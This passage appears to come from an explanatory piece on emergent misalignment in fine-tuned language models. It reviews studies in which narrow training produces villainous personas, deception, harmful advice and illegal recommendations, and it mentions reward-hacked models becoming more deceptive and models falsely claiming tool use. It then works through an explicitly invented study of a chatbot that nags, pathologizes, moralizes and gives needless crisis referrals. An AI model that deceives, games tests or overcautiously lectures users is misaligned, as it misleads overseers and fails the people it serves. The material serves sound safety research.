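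The removal also kept the model from learning the narrow bad behavior in its training examples, and its score on that behavior fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf measured both outcomes on the same alignment scale, so they aren't independent results. Giving reckless advice may be just one expression of the shared disposition. Or the removal may have prevented the model from representing bad characters at all, which would block the training whether or not one disposition links the behaviors.

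In a later study, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo and others report that a model can learn the narrow task in its training data without becoming generally misaligned, but that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution. The link between the behaviors may therefore be a strong tendency in how models learn rather than a necessity.

### Different data, different misbehavior

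Wang and colleagues found that different training datasets raised bad behaviors in different proportions, which shouldn't happen if one variable produced them all. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control or to violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Training on obviously wrong advice led to more absurd and satirical answers than training on subtly wrong advice.

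The ten features also had different effects. Adding the toxic persona feature led the model to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors. Adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. No single feature reproduced the whole pattern of misbehavior in any of the fine-tuned models. The features' directions were more similar to each other than random directions would be, but clearly not identical.

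Applied to these results, the proportional-shift test rejects a model in which training affects the behaviors only through one variable. The behaviors could still share a cause, because training on false answers could strengthen a villainous persona and, separately, make false answers more likely.

Domingues and colleagues provide a larger comparison. They trained each of their eight models on 13 datasets, for 104 fine-tuned copies, and measured eight behaviors, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and help with weapons of mass destruction. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training data and scored each change as a share of the room left for it:

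shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A rise from 0% to 50% counts the same as a rise from 50% to 75%. The average shift was 0.23, compared with −0.02 after training on good answers, usually to the same prompts.

A single component explained 77.5% of the variance in these shifts, and all eight behaviors rose with it. Deception and help with weapons varied partly on their own. This is weaker evidence of a general factor than it looks, because the researchers had first subtracted each dataset's average effect, which left mainly differences between models. Average shifts ranged from 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B. If fine-tuning changes some models more than others, all eight behaviors will correlate even if they have separate causes. The researchers suspect that Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed because their training method left much of its unusual architecture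 untouched. Subtracting each model's average instead would show whether the behaviors also rise and fall together from one dataset to another.

Fine-tuned copies with the same overall rate of misalignment can also behave very differently. Of 1,317 pairs with identical rates on the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviors. When the researchers retested the same copy on a different sample of questions, the largest difference was typically only 0.07. Each copy came from a single training run, though, so some of the variation may be due to chance in training.

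### Sensitivity to the question

Misalignment also depends heavily on the format of the question. Betley and colleagues found that all their insecure-code models, including some that had seemed unaffected, gave misaligned answers more often when they had to answer in a Python template. They also trained GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model told to be evil. The resulting model was most misaligned when questions imitated the format of its training examples.

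Li and colleagues propose that the behavior spreads to prompts similar to the training prompts. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and measured how far each one was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the models gave more evil answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Averaging the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reporting the best layer made the correlation look somewhat stronger, but the pattern held across many layers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that activations from before the narrow training could predict which questions would later get misaligned answers.

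Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. When they used a system prompt to make the original models evil, the correlation with distance averaged only −0.08. In Olmo, however, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil prompt, close to the −0.65 after fine-tuning. A model could also learn a persona that depends on context, playing a villain mainly in conversations that resemble its training examples. Distance predicts where the misbehavior will appear but doesn't identify the mechanism that produces it.

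Some of the sensitivity is hard to reconcile with any stable character. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of each question, which left its meaning almost unchanged. A model's average evilness score over 30 replies to each version then varied by 51 to 74 points out of 100. A tester who used only one wording could easily miss a behavior that was common under another.

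*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a different explanation, in which training damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct instead of moving the Assistant toward a particular villain. To distinguish the two explanations, the paper proposes training a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve how each of its other personas answers questionnaires. If the Assistant still became harmful while the other personas stayed distinct, emergent misalignment would not require that damage.

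### What training and steering established together

Wang and colleagues showed that training on insecure code strengthens a villainous feature, that adding this feature to a model without that training produces similar misbehavior, and that subtracting it from a trained model suppresses the misbehavior. Earlier training experiments had shown that a narrow dataset can cause many unrelated behaviors, but it could have done so through many separate internal changes. Steering was needed to test whether the feature causes the misbehavior, though it couldn't show that training strengthens the feature. Nadaf found that, in one model, broad misalignment doesn't develop when related directions are missing during training.

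Together, these results make it likely that a small group of persona features is a common cause of much of the misbehavior in these models. The features have different effects, and each dataset produces its own mixture of them, so the results don't support a single "evil" variable that accounts for all the misbehavior.

Nadaf reports the overall rate of misalignment after removal, so it remains unclear how much each behavior depends on the shared directions. Measuring deception, harmful advice and illegal recommendations separately would show whether they disappear together. Repeating this in the same model with insecure code and bad advice as training data would also test whether the two kinds of data work through the same variable, which Li and colleagues dispute.

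It is also unclear whether these features cause bad behavior in models that were never trained on bad examples. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in Betley's test, so subtracting the toxic persona feature couldn't have reduced the number. Other cases in the OpenAI study suggest that the feature is not always responsible. Fine-tuning on ordinary human-written text sometimes led to misaligned answers while the feature hardly changed, though many of those answers were also close to incoherent. Models trained to cheat on programming tests became more deceptive, but adding a separate deception feature to GPT-4o made it more likely to pretend it had used tools it didn't have, while adding the toxic persona feature did not.

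A developer could test the toxic persona feature's role in everyday use by subtracting it from a released model on prompts that sometimes elicit harmful replies.

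## A worked test for nagging, pathologizing and moralizing

Suppose a developer's chatbot nags, pathologizes and moralizes, and the staff suspect that overprotectiveness causes all three. They have full access to the model, so they can run every kind of test. **This example is invented, including all the staff's results.** Only the findings credited to named works are real.

### Choosing the comparison behaviors

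The staff measure four more behaviors, because the three habits alone can't show whether an intervention has changed overprotectiveness or just changed the replies in general.

| Behavior | Example | Reason for measuring it |
|---|---|---|
| Needless crisis referrals | Giving a helpline number to someone happily building a model railway | Overprotectiveness should raise it too |
| Disbelief of the user's own account | "You say you're loving it, but are you really?" | Distrust of users should raise it, but overprotectiveness might not |
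| Too many bullet points | Splitting a two-sentence answer into six bullets | It has nothing to do with protecting anyone, so it should stay the same |
| Fitting concern | Warning the driver who keeps nodding off | It is desirable, so a fall means the model has become less attentive |

The staff keep crisis referrals out of every steering vector and training example, so any rise in referrals can't come from the examples. The test includes disbelief because Bram Cohen's guess that Claude assumes users are up to something is about distrust rather than overprotectiveness. It also includes bullet points because they tend to multiply in long replies, so an increase should help identify a vector that mainly makes the model write more.

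### Writing down the predictions

Before running any tests, the staff write down what each explanation predicts. They choose one of several possible causal chains, in which nagging leads to pathologizing. The model tells the user to go to bed, then names a disorder as the reason. Each row in the factor analysis will be a fine-tuned copy of the model.

| Explanation | Remove the prompt instruction | Factor analysis with a second judge | Steer toward one behavior | Train on one behavior | Remove the suspected dataset |
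|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One internal trait | All stay, or all fall together | One factor with either judge | All three rise | All three rise | All fall, unless other data also feed the trait |
| One prompt instruction | All fall | No factor, unless some copies obey the instruction more than others | Only that one rises | Only that one rises | No change |
| One training source, separate habits | No change | No factor | Only that one rises | Only that one rises | All fall |
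| Nagging leads to pathologizing | No change | These two correlate with either judge | Nagging raises both; pathologizing raises only itself | Same as steering | Both fall if the data taught nagging |
| Judge error | Scores fall together if the tone softens | One factor with the original judge only | All scores rise, but only with the original judge | Same as steering | Scores fall together if the tone softens |

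No column separates all five explanations. Removing the dataset can give the same result whether the model has one trait or three separate habits, and steering can't show whether the cause is a prompt instruction or a training source. Each row also assumes a single explanation, but a real model might fit two rows at once.

### Baseline rates

The staff write 400 prompts for each behavior, each about a different situation, and collect one reply per prompt. The model nags in 12% of replies to the nagging prompts (95% confidence interval 9.2% to 15.6%), pathologizes in 9% of replies to the pathologizing prompts (6.6% to 12.2%) and moralizes in 15% of replies to the moralizing prompts (11.8% to 18.8%).

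These are Wilson intervals, one of the methods that Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend for yes-or-no scores. The more common formula is

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of prompts).

With 400 prompts, the two methods nearly agree, and the common formula gives 8.8% to 15.2% for nagging. But the common formula is unreliable in small samples. If a pilot of 100 prompts had found no crisis referrals, the formula would have given an interval of 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval would have been 0% to 3.7%.

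Using 400 different situations also keeps the margin of error down. If the staff had written 100 situations in four versions each, and the model always nagged in all four versions or in none, they would have had only 100 independent results and twice the margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test.

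Collecting more replies to the same prompts helps less than writing new prompts. Suppose a third of the variance in nagging comes from differences between prompts and the rest from chance in the model's wording. Five replies to each of the 400 prompts would reduce the margin of error from about ±3.2 points to ±2.2, but 2,000 different prompts would reduce it to ±1.4. This assumes the staff want to know how the model behaves on prompts of this kind. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes this from measuring how the model performs on one fixed set of prompts, which gives a narrower interval.

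### Ruling out the instruction and the judge

The model's system prompt includes an instruction to look after the user's wellbeing. When the staff replace it with neutral text, the rates are 11%, 9% and 14%. With one reply per prompt, the margin of error for the change in nagging is ±4.4 points, so the instruction could still cause nearly half the nagging.

The staff therefore collect five replies per prompt in each condition, and the rates stay the same. Because both conditions use the same prompts, they can compare results prompt by prompt, as Miller recommends. If the differences between prompts are the same in both conditions, they cancel out, and the margin shrinks to ±1.6 points. The instruction can then account for at most about 2.6 of the 12 points. The other two behaviors give similar results, so the staff rule out the instruction as the main cause.

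To check the judge, they fine-tune 150 copies of the model on ordinary conversations in different styles and score each behavior on a separate set of prompts. The original judge reads the replies as written. A second judge, from another company, reads them after a separate model has rewritten them in a flat tone, keeping all advice, diagnoses and moral comments.

| Pair of behaviors | Correlation, original judge | Correlation, second judge |
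|---|---|---|
| Nagging and pathologizing | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Nagging and moralizing | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Pathologizing and moralizing | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Nagging and crisis referrals | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Pathologizing and crisis referrals | 0.55 | 0.42 |

With the original judge, one factor seems to connect all three habits. With the second, moralizing is no longer part of that factor, so its correlations with the other two probably came from a bossy tone. Disbelief doesn't correlate above 0.1 with any of the other habits. The staff check a sample of the second judge's scores against human ratings and use that judge for all the rates reported here.

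Nagging, pathologizing and crisis referrals still vary together, with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. But a one-factor model of three behaviors nearly always fits, so these loadings don't establish a trait. The staff needed a fourth behavior for a stricter test and had hoped to use disbelief.

### The cross-steering results

The staff build a steering vector for each of the three habits and choose a strength that keeps the replies coherent. Random vectors of the same length change the rate of each habit by at most one point.

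| Behavior | No steering | Toward nagging | Toward pathologizing | Toward moralizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagging | 12% | 46% | 29% | 13% |
| Pathologizing | 9% | 31% | 52% | 10% |
| Moralizing | 15% | 17% | 16% | 55% |
| Needless crisis referrals | 6% | 15% | 19% | 6% |
| Disbelief | 8% | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Too many bullet points | 30% | 32% | 31% | 33% |
| Fitting concern | 84% | 88% | 87% | 83% |

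The table contains 18 possible side effects, six for each vector. If none of them were real, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about one false positive on average. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Comparing every pair without a correction produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%.

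The staff use Holm's version, which is less strict but gives the same protection. They sort the 18 p-values, compare the smallest with 0.05/18, the next with 0.05/17, and so on, and stop at the first one that fails. Four side effects pass. Nagging and pathologizing each rise when the staff steer toward the other, and crisis referrals rise with both vectors. The fifth, a rise in disbelief from 8% to 14%, fails because its p-value of about 0.007 is above 0.05/14, or about 0.0036, though it would have passed as a single test. The staff note it for retesting with new prompts.

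Moralizing looks separate from nagging and pathologizing. Steering toward moralizing raises it by 40 points and hardly changes anything else, and neither of the other vectors raises it by more than 2 points. A weak link is still possible, because the margin of error for the nagging vector's effect on moralizing runs from −3 to +7 points.

The number of bullet points barely changes, so the vectors don't seem to work by making replies more elaborate. Crisis referrals rise even though none of the examples contained them, which suggests that whatever connects nagging with pathologizing also extends to crisis referrals.

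### Training on one behavior

Next, the staff collect examples of each habit, delete any sentence that shows one of the other two, and fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each set. They also train a copy on neutral examples in the same style to measure the kind of drift that Hunter and colleagues found.

| Training examples | Nagging | Pathologizing | Moralizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10% | 8% | 12% |
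| Nagging | 40% | 27% | 13% |
| Pathologizing | 13% | 45% | 12% |
| Moralizing | 10% | 9% | 52% |

After training on nagging, moralizing falls below the original model's 15%, but it falls one point further in the neutral copy, so the drop reflects drift rather than the training on nagging.

Training on nagging raises pathologizing by 19 points, but training on pathologizing raises nagging by only 3, with a margin of error of 4.4. The staff predicted this pattern if nagging leads to pathologizing. It counts against a shared trait, but not decisively, since supervised fine-tuning often has lopsided side effects and the staff trained only one copy on each set of examples.

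### Removing the suspected dataset

The staff suspect 5,000 training conversations in which an assistant looks after tired and lonely users. They train five versions of the model without these conversations, each with a different random seed, and five more without 5,000 unrelated conversations instead. The versions without the unrelated conversations average 12% for nagging, 9% for pathologizing and 15% for moralizing, the same as the original model. Those without the suspected conversations average 4%, 4% and 14%.

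If the rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error for each change is about ±2.9 points. Nagging fell by 8 points and pathologizing by 5, both more than the margin of error, but moralizing fell by only 1. The conversations are therefore a training source for nagging and pathologizing, while most of the moralizing must come from somewhere else.

Crisis referrals fall from 6% to 2%, and disbelief and bullet points stay the same. Fitting concern falls from 84% to 73%, so the retrained model warns fewer of the drivers who are nodding off. The same conversations evidently also taught the model to look after people who need it. The developer should try editing the nagging and the diagnoses out of those conversations before deleting them. The drop in fitting concern also raises doubts about the name "overprotectiveness", because the model may have learned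 concern in general and apply it too readily.

### The proportional-shift test in log-odds

The staff now test whether each influence shifts the habits in proportion to their loadings. Because floor effects distort percentages, they measure the shifts in log-odds:

shift = ln(new rate / (1 − new rate)) − ln(old rate / (1 − old rate)).

When steering raises nagging from 12% to 46%, the shift is −0.16 − (−1.99) = 1.83.

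*Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) used a model on this scale to test whether antidepressants relieve all symptoms of depression equally. In data from 24 trials, the effects varied across symptoms, with a standard deviation nearly as large as the average effect. Even the items of a widely used measure can therefore shift unequally.

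The loadings have to be in log-odds too. Each behavior's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5 across the 150 copies, so the second judge's loadings of 0.8 for nagging and 0.6 for pathologizing become 1.2 and 0.9. For moralizing, the staff first use a loading of 0.65 from the original judge's correlations, because those correlations suggested a trait behind all three behaviors.

They also add a system prompt that describes the users as fragile without mentioning advice, illness or ethics, so it isn't aimed at any one behavior. It raises nagging to 24% and both pathologizing and moralizing to 16%. Each cell in the next table gives the shift, then the shift divided by the loading.

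| Influence | Nagging (loading 1.2) | Pathologizing (0.9) | Moralizing (0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagging vector | 1.83 → 1.53 | 1.51 → 1.68 | 0.15 → 0.23 |
| Pathologizing vector | 1.10 → 0.91 | 2.39 → 2.66 | 0.08 → 0.12 |
| Moralizing vector | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.12 → 0.13 | 1.94 → 2.98 |
| "Fragile users" prompt | 0.84 → 0.70 | 0.66 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.12 |
| Suspected dataset removed | −1.19 → −0.99 | −0.86 → −0.96 | −0.08 → −0.12 |

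If a single trait caused all three habits, the three divided figures in each row would be roughly equal. They clearly aren't, because moralizing hardly changes when the other two do. The single-trait explanation would fit the nagging vector better with the second judge's loading for moralizing, which is only about 0.1. The vector's figure for moralizing would then be 1.5, close to the other two. But with a loading that small, the trait would explain less than 1% of the variance in moralizing.

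Nagging and pathologizing pass the test for the nagging vector, the "fragile users" prompt and the dataset. The dataset result is weak support, since the margin of error for the difference between −0.99 and −0.96 is about ±0.8. The pair fails for the pathologizing vector, which changes pathologizing almost three times as much as expected from the change in nagging. A shared trait therefore can't be the only influence on pathologizing, but the two behaviors may still share one. The staff built this vector from pathologizing replies, so they would expect it to affect pathologizing directly as well as through the trait.

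### Why a chain still fits

Passing the test doesn't show that an underlying trait causes the two habits. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt point out that their result holds even if the measures affect one another, or if one measure is a multiple of the factor. If nagging leads to both pathologizing and crisis referrals, the factor is nagging itself, and anything that changes nagging will shift the others in proportion.

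The staff can look at this more closely with ratios. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, show that when a treatment acts only through a latent variable, the ratio of its effects on two measures equals the ratio of their loadings. Here that ratio, pathologizing over nagging, is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. These are the observed ratios for everything that changed nagging without being aimed at pathologizing:

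| Influence | Pathologizing shift ÷ nagging shift |
|---|---|
| Nagging vector | 0.83 |
| Training on nagging | 0.81 |
| "Fragile users" prompt | 0.78 |
| Suspected dataset removed | 0.73 |

A chain in which nagging leads to pathologizing easily explains these figures, because pathologizing would rise by about 0.8 for each unit of nagging, whatever caused the nagging. A shared trait explains the results for the prompt and perhaps the dataset. It explains the results for the nagging vector and the training on nagging less well, because both should have strengthened nagging directly as well as through the trait, which would have lowered the ratio of pathologizing to nagging. The margins of error range from about ±0.3 to ±0.6, so the results only hint at a chain.

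The main evidence against a one-way chain is that steering toward pathologizing raises nagging from 12% to 29%. The staff reread the replies they used to build the steering vector and find that many diagnoses come with advice to rest, so the vector may include some nagging. They had deleted such advice from the training examples, which could explain why training on pathologizing had so little effect on nagging. Each habit might also cause the other, though the training result gives little evidence of this.

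A further experiment could test whether the advice leads to the diagnoses or one trait produces both. The staff would steer the model toward nagging again, but delete each sentence of unrequested advice and have the model write a different one before continuing. If the diagnoses stay near 31%, the model doesn't need to nag before it diagnoses, which favors a trait. If they fall back to about 9%, the advice was producing them. The staff would also need to rebuild the pathologizing vector from replies without advice and check whether steering with it still increases nagging.

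### What different kinds of access allow

An outsider who can only send prompts and read replies could have done a useful part of this study. They could measure the baseline rates, bring in a second judge, compare system prompts and use the "fragile users" prompt. They could also check whether advice usually comes before the diagnosis in replies that contain both. This would be an easy way to get evidence about the chain, though a trait could produce the same order. If they reach the model only through an app, they can't remove the developer's hidden instructions, so they can't rule out those instructions as the cause.

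Steering and direction removal require the model's weights, or a developer willing to run the experiment. Fine-tuning sometimes requires neither, because some companies let customers fine-tune closed models. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o this way. An outsider could train on one behavior and measure the others without seeing any activations. Someone who runs the experiments on an open model learns about that model, and would need separate evidence that a closed one works the same way.

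Only someone with the training data, the rewards and enough computing power can remove a suspected source and retrain, so published weights alone aren't enough.

The wording of a conclusion should match the access behind it. These are statements that the invented results would support.

| Access | Supported conclusion | Unsupported conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | "Describing users as fragile raises this model's nagging from 12% to 24% and its pathologizing from 9% to 16%. We found no clear change in moralizing." | "The model has an overprotective trait." |
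| Model weights | "Steering this model toward nagging also makes it pathologize more. A shared trait could explain this, and so could nagging that leads to diagnoses." | "Its developer trained it to be overprotective." |
| Training pipeline | "Removing these 5,000 conversations cuts nagging by about two-thirds and pathologizing by about half, with little effect on moralizing." | "These conversations gave the model one trait that causes both habits." |

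Each supported statement includes what someone changed and what happened next. A null result also needs a margin of error. "The nagging vector doesn't affect moralizing" should be "the nagging vector changes moralizing by somewhere between −3 and +7 points", because a 7-point rise would be almost half the model's usual rate.
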